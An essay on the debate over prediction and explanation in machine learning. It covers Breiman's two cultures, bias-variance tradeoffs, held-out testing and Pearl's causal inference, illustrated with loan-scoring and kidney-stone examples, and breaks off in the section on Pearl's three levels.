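# The New Methodenstreit in Machine Learning: Prediction, Explanation and the Interpretation of Learned Models

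## The old dispute over method and its new form in machine learning

*Methodenstreit* is German for a dispute over method. Historians mostly use the word for a series of quarrels in the German-speaking universities of the late nineteenth century over whether economics, history and the study of society should look for general laws, as physics does. Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar with posts in the law faculty at Brussels and the science faculty at Nijmegen, revived the word in a June 2022 talk called *The New 'Methodenstreit' in ML*. In machine learning (ML), a program arrives at a rule by fitting data, rather than a person writing the rule. The new dispute is over whether accurate prediction is enough to give us knowledge, or whether knowledge also requires an account of causes or meaning. Statisticians, psychologists and philosophers of science argue about much the same thing, mostly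 without using her term.

### One refused loan

Raidl, Bordt and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, list bank loans among the everyday decisions that algorithms may now make and that involve value judgments. Suppose a woman applies for a loan of 10,000 euros, and the bank's software estimates a 30 per cent chance that she will default. The bank refuses everyone above 20 per cent, so it sends her a rejection letter.

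She might ask whether the forecast was accurate. For a single person this is hard even to make sense of, since she would either have repaid or defaulted. Nobody will find out which, because the bank did not lend. But the bank can check whether, among the many past borrowers with scores near 30 per cent, about three in ten defaulted.

Or she might ask what caused the output. She can answer this by looking at how the software works. With the same income and half the existing debt, for example, her score would have been 18 per cent and she would have received the loan. To understand what the score means, she also has to know what the bank decided to count as a default. If it counts three missed payments in a year, a borrower who missed three payments but later repaid in full is a defaulter in its records, and no arithmetic on the score will reveal that. Finally, she might ask whether the refusal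 was justified. Hildebrandt (2023) argues in *Qualification and Quantification in Machine Learning* that an account of how the software works cannot settle this on its own.

One of these questions can have a good answer while another has a bad one. The bank's scores may be right on average even if the refusal was unlawful, and the bank may know exactly which entry led to the refusal but still have a model that forecasts poorly.

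### How a bank fits a model and tests it

Say the bank has records of 10,000 finished loans. Each record gives the borrower's income, existing debt and number of recent addresses, plus a label: 1 for a default, 0 for a loan repaid. The engineers choose a form for the function that will turn a borrower's entries into a score. A simple one multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The weights start out arbitrary. A fitting procedure then measures the error between scores and labels, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats until the error stops falling. If x stands for a borrower's entries, y for the label and w for the weights, the procedure looks for the w that makes the average of L(f(x, w), y) over the training records as small as possible, where f is the function and L is a penalty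 for the gap between score and label. Engineers fit a neural network the same way, but its function is far more complicated and has millions or billions of weights.

Training produces a learned model, a mathematical function whose parameters are fitted to data rather than written by a person. *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes the model in this sense, with its weights already determined, from the method, such as deep learning, which includes the learning process. The distinction matters because an engineer can know every line of the fitting procedure and still have little idea what the resulting function does with a particular application.

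A small error on the training records is very little evidence that a model will work for new borrowers. A table that stores every past borrower's file next to its label makes no errors on those files but is useless for anyone new, and a function with enough weights can come close to being such a table. So the engineers fit the model on, say, 8,000 records and hold back 2,000. In machine learning, the model's outputs for those 2,000 records count as predictions because the records were not used in the fit, even though the loans all ended years ago. If the model does about as well on the held-out records as on the training records, it has learned something more general than the individual files.

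The held-out records are a random sample of the same loan data, so the test is informative about future applicants only insofar as they resemble past borrowers. The data also excludes everyone the bank turned away. A model can even pass the test because its data leaks the answer. Hildebrandt cites work by Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols on systems said to predict court rulings. The legal texts in the training data already revealed the outcome, so the systems were classifying decided cases rather than forecasting rulings. Holding back some of the texts would not expose such a leak if the held-out texts also revealed the outcome.

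### Two quarrels with one name

The name *Methodenstreit* first referred to a dispute between economists. In 1883 Carl Menger, of the Austrian school, published a book on the method of the social sciences that set out his own position and attacked the historical school then dominant in German economics. *Social Sciences and the 'Methodenstreit'*, a summary of a 1978 journal article, dates the dispute from that book. Menger's opponent was Gustav von Schmoller, who, according to Božilović (2017) in *Antinomies of Research Methods in Social Sciences*, held that universal economic laws were unattainable and that observation could establish only the laws of a given society in a given period. Schmoller and his colleagues reportedly had students study their own home towns and regions. Menger wanted to begin with general theory, built up from the conduct of individuals, and then apply it to cases.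 Božilović reports the harsh verdict that the historical school gathered an enormous amount of material but did not improve economics.

Writers later extended the name to a wider dispute over whether the human sciences should explain at all in the way that physics does. The usual terms for it are *Erklären*, explaining by laws or causes, and *Verstehen*, understanding an action by its meaning to those involved. They became standard mainly through the philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey, whose *Introduction to the Human Sciences* also appeared in 1883. His best-known formula is "We explain nature, but understand spiritual life." As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Dilthey* (2008) reconstructs his argument, the natural sciences find causal laws because they leave out most of what we experience and keep a few abstract quantities. The human sciences cannot do that, because they study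 people who value things and pursue purposes, and those values and purposes are part of what a historian wants to know.

Dilthey drew this line less sharply than readers might suppose. In 1894 Wilhelm Windelband proposed dividing the sciences into those that seek laws, which he called nomothetic, and those that describe what is singular, which he called idiographic. Dilthey rejected this division because linguistics and economics look for regularities, much of natural science describes particular things, and a singular fact only becomes meaningful within some regularity. He thought causal laws of economic growth or of scientific progress might well be found, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he ruled out overarching laws of human progress.

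Max Weber, a generation younger, was involved in both disputes. Schmoller was an early mentor, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Weber* (2007) reports Weber's keen interest in Schmoller's dispute with Menger. Weber thought one needs both *Verstehen* and *Erklären*. In *Definition of Sociology*, he wrote that sociology interprets social action in order to explain it causally. We see a man chopping wood and understand at once what he is doing. We understand why when we learn that he works for a wage, needs firewood, or is working off a fit of rage. But such an interpretation, however clear it seems, remains "a peculiarly plausible hypothesis" until somebody compares it with the course of events. Weber's example of an interpretation that fits the evidence is Gresham's law, on which undervalued coin disappears from circulation. It makes sense that people would rather spend the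 worse coin and keep the better, and statistics show that the better coin does disappear.

Weber was equally firm that a regularity remains an "incomprehensible statistical probability" if nobody can connect it with what people meant by their actions, however high the probability is and however precisely it is measured.

That fairly describes much of what learned models find. Suppose the bank's model gives higher risk scores to people who have had three addresses in two years, and the held-out records confirm the pattern. One of these people is a tenant whom landlords keep evicting, and another is a soldier whom the army keeps posting elsewhere. Weber warned that outwardly similar conduct can have quite different motives. The link between frequent moves and risk is real, but it is still unclear what kind of conduct it reflects.

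Weber calls an account "causally adequate" when experience shows that events will probably go the same way again, which is roughly what a held-out test measures. People who ask for causal explanation today usually also want to know how the outcome would have differed if something had been changed. Weber gets closer to this elsewhere in the same text, when he recommends comparing cases that differ in one decisive point, or imagining a chain of motives with one link removed and working out what would have followed.

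### Which quarrel Hildebrandt revived

Hildebrandt gave her talk at "Explaining Machines", a conference held in Bielefeld on 23 and 24 June 2022. The organiser, TRR 318, a joint research centre of Bielefeld and Paderborn universities, intended the title to be ambiguous, meaning either people explaining machines or machines explaining themselves. According to COHUBICOL's *Hildebrandt presented on 'The Methodenstreit in Machine Learning'*, a notice from her own research project, she discussed the different senses of explanation and called for "a new hermeneutics" (theory of interpretation) of computational systems. The resulting article appeared in the journal *Sociologica* in March 2023, in a symposium named after the conference.

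There, Hildebrandt revives the wider dispute between the natural and human sciences. She names Dilthey and Weber as its key figures and does not mention Menger or Schmoller.

The choice between the two disputes changes who is on whose side. In the economists' dispute, machine learning falls near Schmoller, with those who collect particulars and distrust theory, while the critics who demand a causal model take Menger's side. Much of the present argument between forecasters and causal modellers follows these lines, but the question of what a score means hardly comes up. In Dilthey's dispute, forecasters and causal modellers are on the same side, since both can treat conduct from outside, as measurable behaviour, while their opponent asks what people meant by it. This dispute is more useful to a lawyer. European data protection law promises people "meaningful information about the logic involved"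 in certain automated decisions, and Hildebrandt doubts that a model's mathematics can supply the meaning. She would look instead at the reasons for a decision, as distinct from its causes, and at the proxies, the measurable stand-ins that designers choose for things such as risk.

Her history covers Dilthey, behaviourist psychology, the clash between Karl Popper and the Frankfurt School, the "Science Wars" and the economics of nudging in about a page. Weber opposed a single method for all the sciences, but her account is so brief that a reader could conclude he opposed causal explanation. Her own position is closer to his than the talk of war suggests. She calls understanding a precondition for explaining, and says that she does not want to romanticise understanding by ignoring explanations.

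The label "new *Methodenstreit*" is hers, and hardly anyone else seems to use it. She drops the "new" in the article. The dispute is much broader than the label. Three months before the talk, Boge, Grünke and Hillerbrand (2022), in *Minds and Machines Special Issue*, had introduced a journal issue under the question "Prediction Without Explanation?", using as examples astrophysicists' searches for rare celestial objects and particle physicists' searches for new physics. *Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science* (2020) points out that scientists can learn and predict with machine learning without knowing whether the result can be understood, though this point is complicated by philosophers' disagreement about what understanding is.

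### Two questions about a learned model

Suppose the bank says in its letter that it refused the loan because the applicant had three addresses in two years. This could be a claim about the model, which the bank could check by changing the entry from three to one, leaving the rest alone, and running the model again to see whether the score drops below 20 per cent. It could also be a claim that moving house makes people default. Testing that would require knowing how repayments would change if people moved less, which running the model again cannot show. Repayments might not change at all, because people who lose their jobs tend both to move and to default. The letter could therefore be correct about why the model gave its score even if moving does not cause default.

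We can ask what a learned model teaches us about the world, or how we can understand the model itself, and the two questions need different evidence. The word "explanation" is used for both, which is one reason people misunderstand each other. *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (2024) describes how the first question leads to the second. Researchers fit a model hoping to understand a phenomenon, and end up with "yet another phenomenon that needs an explanation". That seems right for a large neural network, but it is too strong for the bank's function, whose handful of weights anyone can read in a minute. Yet reading those weights doesn't explain why people who move a lot default more, so even a perfectly transparent model can leave the phenomenon unexplained.

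People who think prediction suffices hold that a model is justified once it forecasts well on cases it was not fitted to, whether or not anyone can say why. Those who insist on causes reply that a forecast does not show what would happen if someone intervened, which is what a science, or a bank that wants fewer defaults, needs to know. A third position holds that claims about why a model gives its outputs need their own standards of interpretation, because good forecasts do not show that those claims are correct.

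There is evidence that such standards are missing. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods for explaining a model's outputs after training, using four real-world datasets and eight predictive models, and found that the methods often disagreed. The data scientists in its user study had no principled way of choosing between them. If the bank ran two such methods on the same refusal, one might rank the applicant's debt first and the other her addresses, and the staff would have no good grounds for telling her which to believe.

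## Prediction: how a false model can forecast better than a true one

The statistician Leo Breiman made the best-known argument for judging models by their forecasts. He had given up academic probability theory to work as a freelance consultant, and spent thirteen years outside the university. When he joined the statistics department at Berkeley in 1980, he was bemused to find that almost every article in the field's journals began by assuming a formula that had generated the data. His clients had wanted predictions, such as a warning of tomorrow's smog or a quick way to tell whether a chemical contained chlorine.

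### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, pictures nature as a box that takes in inputs x and produces a response y. Statisticians in what he calls the data modelling culture fill the box with a formula, often a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. They estimate the weights and test whether the data could have come from such a formula. People in the algorithmic modelling culture treat the inside of the box as unknown, look for any function of x that gets close to y, and judge it by its accuracy on cases they held back. Breiman guessed that 98 per cent of statisticians were data modellers.

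His main complaint was that conclusions drawn from a fitted formula describe the formula, and apply to nature only if the formula resembles it. The usual tests were too weak to show whether it did. In a simulation with seven inputs, he made the true relationship increasingly nonlinear, and the standard tests did not reject a linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme. Predicting held-out cases is a stricter test. In the 1970s he had worked on forecasting ozone in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables. The team fitted its equations to five years of records and kept two more years for testing. The project failed because the final equation gave too many false alarms.

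Even a formula that fits well may be one of many. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30. A statistician usually keeps the set with the lowest error, but many other sets come within one per cent of it, and they may share hardly any variables. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. He once trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, with different random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, counts the effect among Breiman's key arguments against data models, since a data modeller could not tell which model had generated the data. But his neural network, which belongs to the algorithmic culture, showed the same effect, and this is a reason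 not to read any single well-fitting model of either kind as a description of nature.

Breiman's preferred method was the random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts cases by a series of yes–no questions and grows from a slightly different random version of the data. The forest's output is the trees' majority vote. He graded single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. On a set of breast cancer records, the forest's error was 2.9 per cent, against 5.9 per cent for a single tree.

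Breiman denied that the random forest's F for interpretability meant giving up on knowledge, and he supported this with data on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. Calling everyone a survivor gives an error of 20.6 per cent. On held-out patients, logistic regression, the standard method for such data, had an error of 17.4 per cent and the forest 12.3 per cent. To find out which of the 19 variables mattered, Breiman shuffled the values of one variable among the held-out patients and measured how much the forest's error rose. Variables 12 and 17 stood out, whereas the logistic regression gave most weight to 7 and 11. Variables 12 and 17 were so closely correlated that either could replace the other. An earlier analysis had resampled the same patients 500 times, found that the list of important variables kept changing, and concluded that it should not be taken too seriously. Breiman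 could now explain much of this instability, because a model that already contains variable 12 gains little from adding 17. He concluded that higher predictive accuracy goes with more reliable information about the underlying mechanism.

One of Breiman's own figures casts some doubt on that conclusion. A logistic regression on variable 12 alone had an error of 15.7 per cent, lower than that of a logistic regression on all 19 variables. The figure is somewhat optimistic, because Breiman picked variable 12 after analysing the full dataset. Still, few doctors would conclude from it that the other 18 variables have no bearing on who survives hepatitis.

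### The replies of Cox and Efron

David Cox, a British statistician whose model for survival times Breiman had named among the overused defaults, wrote one of several replies that the journal printed with the article. He preferred to start from a question rather than from data, though he accepted that a black box may be the better choice for short-term economic forecasts or flood warnings, where tomorrow's conditions are much like those in the records. But much prediction is about different conditions, such as what would happen to cancer rates if doctors cut their use of X-rays by a tenth. Cox thought that such a forecast needs some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman quoted this passage in his rejoinder and agreed with it, but he rejected the idea that one should therefore begin every problem with a formal model.

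Cox also argued that fit should not be the main basis for choosing a model, because statisticians want descriptions that are potentially causal. Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2020), a blog on causal inference hosted at UCLA, quotes this remark in support of causal modelling but leaves out the rest of the sentence, where Cox warns that one type of study can rarely establish causality.

Bradley Efron of Stanford wrote that prediction is enough for the post office, which can use any method that reads handwritten addresses correctly, but that the doctor who collected the hepatitis data also wanted to understand the disease. He also raised the problem of bias. An estimate is unbiased if it would be right on average over many repeated samples, and Efron described twentieth-century statistics as a hundred years of unbiasedness. He argued that algorithms with huge numbers of adjustable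 parameters could only succeed by some form of biased estimation, even if nobody could see where the bias came in. Breiman replied that the more accurately a model predicts, the more faith we can put in the variables it picks out, but this does not follow if Efron was right that these algorithms succeed through biased estimation.

A third commentator, Bruce Hoadley, worked for Fair, Isaac, a company that had sold credit scoring to lenders since the 1960s. Its engineers built their scorecards algorithmically and kept them interpretable, so Hoadley doubted that accuracy and interpretability had to conflict. Breiman thought the company was an exception, but he accepted Hoadley's warning that a model can do well on a test sample and badly on later customers, because conditions change.

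Bradic and Zhu (2021), in *Comments on Leo Breiman's paper "Statistical Modeling"*, recall that statisticians mostly reacted to the article with disbelief. Kass returned to it after twenty years in his own paper, *The Two Cultures*, and still thought that Breiman's observations were important but his analysis was wrong, because he had mistaken one component of science for the whole.

### Explaining and predicting as different jobs

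Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) treats the dispute as one between people with different jobs. She defines explanatory modelling as using statistical models to test causal explanations, and predictive modelling as using a model or algorithm to predict new or future observations.

One of her examples is a study of why people shop online. The researchers begin with a theory that people are more likely to use a website if they find it useful, and that they find it more useful if it is easy to use. Nobody can observe usefulness directly, so the researchers measure it with a questionnaire, and they represent the theory with a statistical function f. The study succeeds if f matches the theory closely enough for a test of f to be a test of the theory. A retailer who only wants to know which visitors will buy something cares about the measured inputs and the purchases, and can use any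 function that forecasts well.

Researchers often assume that a model that explains well will also predict well. Shmueli reports that a search of 1,072 papers from two leading information systems journals found 52 empirical papers with predictive claims. Only seven of these included proper predictive modelling or testing.

She does not advocate black boxes. She sees benchmarking theories as one scientific use of prediction. If the model derived from a theory forecasts almost as well as the best available algorithm, there may be little left to learn about the phenomenon from the existing data. If it does much worse, the theory is missing something in the data.

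### When leaving out a real cause improves the forecast

Efron's remark about bias can be made exact. Suppose the response is y = f(x) + noise, where f is the true function and the noise averages zero with variance s². Someone draws a random sample, fits a function g to it, and uses g on a new case. Over many possible samples g has an average value, which we can call ḡ. The error on the new case then splits into three parts:

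y − g = (y − f) + (f − ḡ) + (ḡ − g)

Now square both sides and average over samples and new cases. The cross-products vanish, because the noise in the new case has nothing to do with the sample, and g differs from its own average by zero on average. What remains is

expected squared error = s² + (f − ḡ)² + variance of g

or noise plus squared bias plus variance. Nobody can reduce the noise by choosing a better function. Bias is the error that would remain even after averaging over endless samples, because the chosen form of function cannot match the truth. Variance is the error that comes from having only one sample, whose accidents move g about. Someone testing a theory wants the bias as small as possible, while a forecaster cares only about the total and will accept some bias in return for a larger cut in variance.

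Suppose a bank wants to forecast how many months borrowers will fall behind. Let x1 be a borrower's total debt and x2 the monthly instalments, both standardised (rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1), with a correlation of r between them. Measure y as a deviation from the average, and suppose the truth is

y = b1x1 + b2x2 + noise.

Both variables matter. The bank can fit the true form, with two coefficients, or a false one that leaves out the instalments.

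The true form has no bias. Each coefficient that the bank estimates from n borrowers adds s²/n to the average squared error, so the two coefficients together add 2s²/n.

The false form has one coefficient, which adds only s²/n in variance. Its bias is also smaller than one might expect, because debt and instalments move together. The fitted slope on debt tends towards b1 + rb2 rather than b1, so it captures part of the missing variable's effect. The forecast omits only the part of x2 that cannot be predicted from debt, x2 − rx1. This has variance 1 − r², so the average squared bias is b2²(1 − r²).

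The false model therefore forecasts better whenever

b2²(1 − r²) < s²/n.

Let b2 = 0.5, r = 0.9 and s² = 4. The left side is 0.25 × 0.19 = 0.0475, whatever the sample size. With 50 borrowers the right side is 4/50 = 0.08, so the bank should leave the instalments out. With 200 borrowers it is 4/200 = 0.02, so the bank should keep them. The two models predict equally well at about 84 borrowers.

| Borrowers in the sample | Expected error, true form | Expected error, debt only |
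|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 + 0.16 = 4.16 | 4 + 0.0475 + 0.08 = 4.1275 |
| 200 | 4 + 0.04 = 4.04 | 4 + 0.0475 + 0.02 = 4.0675 |

These figures are exact for new borrowers with the same debts and instalments as those in the sample, and close for others from the same population.

The inequality is easier to understand if we divide both sides by 1 − r², which makes the right side the variance of the bank's estimate of b2. The rule is then to drop a variable when its true effect is smaller than the standard error of its estimate. With 50 borrowers, that standard error is about 0.65, larger than the true effect of 0.5. The bank would often get the size of the effect badly wrong, and sometimes even its sign, so it forecasts better without the variable.

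In this example the advantage is less than one per cent of the total error, and more data removes it. The advantage is larger when a model has dozens of weak variables, each of which adds its own s²/n.

The better forecaster can be misleading if someone reads it as an explanation. Suppose the true effect of debt, b1, is 0.3. The debt-only model gives it a slope of about 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.75, two and a half times the true effect. That slope correctly describes how much further behind borrowers with more debt fall on average, but it overstates what debt itself does. If a bank spread repayments over a longer period, the instalments would fall while the debt stayed the same, and the model would forecast no improvement.

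### The case for prediction in psychology

The practical case for Breiman's side is strongest in fields where explanations have a poor record. *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* (Yarkoni and Westfall, 2017) argues that psychology has produced intricate theories of mental mechanism that can hardly forecast behaviour. Hundreds of psychology papers have titles in which one thing "predicts" another, but usually the researchers have fitted an equation to data from a group of people and reported how well it fits those same data.

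The article shows how misleading this can be. With 50 people and 20 variables, each with a correlation of only 0.1 with the outcome, the fitted equation will on average appear to explain 45 per cent of the variation. Among new people it explains 2 per cent, and the best such equation for the whole population explains 7 per cent. (The article calls the 20 variables uncorrelated, but then they would explain 20 per cent of the variation in the population. The 7 per cent is right if they also correlate at 0.1 with one another.) With 200 people and five strong variables, the problem almost disappears.

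Fitting the accidents of a sample is called overfitting, and Yarkoni and Westfall think researchers do it too. A psychologist who tries two outcome measures, adds a control variable and stops collecting data once the result is significant has adapted the analysis to one sample, much as an over-flexible equation does. They cite a survey in which 56 per cent of psychologists admitted to checking results during data collection and stopping when they liked what they saw, and a simulation in which a moderate amount of this freedom raised the false positive rate above 60 per cent. Testing predictions on new people exposes both kinds of overfitting, even if the researcher hasn't recorded every choice.

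They still want psychologists to explain behaviour, and they claim that a period of concentrating on prediction would lead to better explanations in the long run. They grant that some behaviour may be too complicated for any model that people can understand. The claim about better explanations is a bet on how research will develop, and the overfitting figures are not evidence for or against it. The figures do show that a good fit to the original data is as little evidence for a psychological theory as it is for the bank's model.

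### The prediction-explanation fallacy

Del Giudice (2024), in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, describes the opposite mistake, in which researchers train a model to forecast as well as possible and then interpret its internals as an explanation of the phenomenon, without considering what they gave up for the accuracy. The debt-only model is a small example of this danger. Modern methods do the same thing on a larger scale through regularisation, which shrinks a model's coefficients and sets many of them to zero. This often improves forecasts even if every variable has some real effect.

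Del Giudice's examples come from brain research. Luo and colleagues trained a classifier to tell men from women by the shape of the cortex, and it was right 97 per cent of the time. They then used its weights to identify the regions where male and female brains mainly differ, and their map showed a few scattered areas. But the method assumed that only a few areas would matter, so the map would probably have looked sparse in any case.

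In another study, Sanchis-Segura and colleagues ran five kinds of classifier on the same brain volumes. All five were between 86 and 90 per cent accurate, and their scores for individual people agreed closely, but the regions that mattered most differed a good deal between classifiers. The researchers took this as evidence against the existence of a typical male and a typical female brain. Del Giudice replies that the classifiers differed because of the Rashomon effect. When many measurements overlap, equally accurate models will rely on different ones, whether or not there is a stable difference between male and female brains, so disagreement between the models is not evidence either way. He does not claim that the researchers' conclusion is false, and they partly revised their analysis after reading an early version of his article.

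His point also applies to Breiman's hepatitis patients. The forest's measure of importance showed that variables 12 and 17 carry much the same information, but it could not show which of them, if either, contributes to patients' deaths.

The worked example does not extend to the largest models. In the classical account, error falls as a model gains parameters, reaches a low point and then rises as variance becomes the main source of error. In very large neural networks, error can fall again once the model has more parameters than training cases, a pattern called double descent. Del Giudice explains that training then produces solutions that are in effect simpler than their parameter count suggests. Such a network may have little bias, so it may represent the phenomenon quite accurately, but in a form that nobody can read. He also notes that simple models often forecast about as well as black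 boxes when the variables are well defined and meaningful, which supports Hoadley's side of the exchange about credit scores.

### How far prediction reaches

None of this shows how accurate the forecasts are. AcaWiki's *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, a summary of an article on method, lists the theoretical limit to predicting complex social systems as an open problem. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg, Kindel and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, the largest direct attempt to measure how well such systems can be predicted in practice.

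The organisers used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many to unmarried parents. They gave researchers data on 4,242 families from the child's birth to age nine, with 12,942 variables per family. The task was to predict six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's school grades, the child's "grit" (perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. The researchers saw the outcomes for half the families. The organisers used another eighth for a public leaderboard and kept the remaining three-eighths for the final test.

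160 teams submitted predictions, many of them using the machine-learning methods of the time. The organisers scored them on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 means perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for material hardship and school grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple regression on four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and a measure from age nine closely related to the outcome. The errors depended far more on the family than on the method, and most teams failed on the same children.

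The Challenge does not establish that lives are unpredictable. The training data covered roughly 2,100 families and six times as many variables, so variance was bound to be a severe problem, and the survey may not have covered the things that mattered. But the Challenge does weaken the hope that a flexible algorithm will find strong patterns in social data that a sociologist's regression missed. By Shmueli's benchmark, the four-variable regression already predicted nearly as well as anyone could from this survey, yet it leaves most of what happened to these children unexplained.

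Even weak forecasts may be useful. Pereira (2025), in *Predictive economics*, proposes a branch of economics in which accuracy on new cases is a legitimate aim in itself. He traces the idea to Milton Friedman's view that models should be judged chiefly by their predictions. His best argument concerns decisions that depend on a forecast. A tax office choosing whom to audit needs to know who is likely to be evading tax, and it can act on that without a theory of evasion. He also cites work reporting that models forecast reoffending better than judges deciding whom to release before trial. As with the bank's rejected applicants, such comparisons are difficult because nobody observes what the people in jail would have done if released.

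Pereira's examples show that predictive models are useful to economists, but they don't settle whether accurate forecasts amount to economic knowledge. He accepts Robert Lucas's 1976 objection that a model built on past regularities can fail once a new policy changes how people behave. The tax office will have the same problem if evaders learn what triggers an audit. Pereira presents predictive economics as a complement to causal work.

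### Whether a correct output is a prediction at all

Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, question whether success on held-out cases counts as prediction. Philosophers of science distinguish predicting a fact from accommodating it. A theory that fits a fact accommodates it if the theory was built to fit it, and predicts it otherwise, even if the fact was already known. Many think predictions are better evidence for a theory, partly because anyone can make a theory fit what they already know.

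On this definition, correct answers on held-out cases seem to count as predictions, since the model was not trained on those cases. Pizzochero and Ratti count them as accommodation. They argue that training selects a model for the patterns in its data, not for the individual cases, and that a held-out case from the same source contains the same patterns.

They illustrate this with a neural network that they trained to detect breast cancer metastases in small images of lymph tissue from one Dutch hospital. They measured the probability that the network gives a random cancerous image a higher score than a random healthy one, where 0.5 is chance. It was 0.98 on held-out slides from the same hospital and 0.94 on 34,904 images from a second hospital, which prepared and stained its slides differently. In their view, the second result mixes prediction and accommodation, because the network had been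 selected for recognizing the look of cancer, which both hospitals share, but had not been trained on the second hospital's stain.

To place an output between the two extremes, they measure how far a new image lies from its nearest training images in the network's internal representation. A score of 0 means the new image coincides with a training image, and 1 means it has nothing in common with any of them. When they used the ten nearest images, the median score at the second hospital was 0.11 for correct answers and 0.19 for wrong ones. The network was also less confident when the score was higher. They repeated the measurement with ESM-2, a large model of protein sequences, on 300 proteins that had entered a database five years after its training data ended, and again found low scores for the correct answers. They conclude that most successful outputs of learned models are closer to accommodation.

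The conceptual argument is more convincing than the measurements. The score relies on the network's measure of similarity, and a network that has learned to ignore staining will therefore place the two hospitals' images close together. The typical scores for correct answers were almost the same at both hospitals, although only the second had unfamiliar slides. Pizzochero and Ratti read this as further support for their view, but it could equally mean that the score doesn't detect the difference they are interested in. In the protein test, each protein gets a single score regardless of how many of its gaps the model fills correctly, so the score cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones within a protein.

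Held-out success is still valuable even if we call it accommodation. Philosophers have valued prediction partly because it guards against overfitting, and a held-out test does that too. But as with the legal texts that revealed the rulings, the test cannot show whether a pattern comes from the disease or from a particular hospital's laboratory. Pizzochero and Ratti therefore look for confirmation in success under changed conditions, which is close to what Cox and Hoadley had asked of Breiman. For the bank, this would mean testing its default scores on borrowers from another region, or from a recession, as well as on the 2,000 records it set aside.

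## Causal explanation: what data alone cannot settle

A recession would test the bank's scores under changed conditions that the bank did not choose. When the bank makes the change itself, it can reach the opposite of the right decision if it mistakes a forecast for the effect of its own action.

To explain an outcome causally is to identify what alteration would have changed it. Such an alteration is called an intervention, which means that someone sets a variable to a value from outside rather than observing that it has that value. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the usual notation, P(y | do(x)), for the probability of y if someone sets X to x in every case. This differs from P(y | x), the probability of y among the cases where X happens to be x.

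In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) use two dice to show that one variable can be excellent evidence about another without affecting it. Let X be the sum of the dice and Y their difference. The dice match (Y = 0) one time in six. When the sum is 2, they always match, since both must be ones, so P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1. Now suppose the person who calls out the sum says "2" whatever the dice show. That sets X from outside without changing the dice, which still match one time in six, so P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) = 1/6.

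Their general method uses a structural causal model, a set of functions that each compute one variable from its causes and from background factors. To work out do(x), one replaces the function that normally sets X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged.

### Two operations for kidney stones

Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, compared treatments for kidney stones in 1,052 patients. Of these, 350 had open surgery (A) and 350 had a percutaneous operation (B), in which the surgeon reaches the stone through a small puncture. A treatment counted as successful if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm three months later. Julious and Mullee (1994), in *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*, used these two operations to show how a comparison can reverse when the patients are divided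 into groups.

| | Open surgery (A) | Percutaneous operation (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better for small stones and for large ones, but worse overall. Surgeons had used it mostly for large stones, which are harder to clear by either method. Stone size is a confounder, a variable that influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

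Write z for stone size. The overall rates and the rates one would get by intervening are both averages over small and large stones, with different weights:

P(y | x) = Σz P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | x, z) P(z)

The first formula uses the mix of stones that each operation's patients actually had. The second uses the mix among all 700 patients, 51 per cent of whom had small stones, because if everyone had open surgery, its patients would be everyone. This gives

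A: 0.51 × 0.931 + 0.49 × 0.730 = 0.833

B: 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.688 = 0.779

The two operations have almost exactly swapped rates.

If surgeons will go on choosing operations as before, an administrator budgeting for next year's repeat operations should use the raw rates. Those rates give 77 expected failures in the next 350 open operations, whereas the adjusted rate gives only 59. But if the hospital used the raw rates to pick one operation for everybody, it would choose B and expect 578 successes in 700 patients. It would get about 545, fewer than the 562 it had before the change.

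The adjusted rates are right only if stone size was the only confounder. If surgeons also avoided open surgery for frail patients, the adjusted rates would still make A look better than it is. Nor can we tell from the counts alone whether to adjust for z at all. Suppose z were instead fever after the operation, with the same counts, and nothing had influenced both the choice of operation and the outcome. Open surgery would then cause many more fevers, and the fevers would be part of the harm it does. Adjusting for fever would wrongly remove that harm from the comparison. The raw rates would be the causal ones, and the hospital should choose B. The same counts can therefore justify opposite choices, depending on whether z came before or after the operation.

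### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts questions into three levels. Questions of association concern what an observation is evidence for, such as how likely a patient who had open surgery is to be free of stones. Questions of intervention concern what an action would lead to, such as what would happen if the hospital gave everyone open surgery. Counterfactual questions concern how a case that has already turned out one way could have gone differently, such as whether open surgery would have removed the stone that a particular patient still has after operation B.

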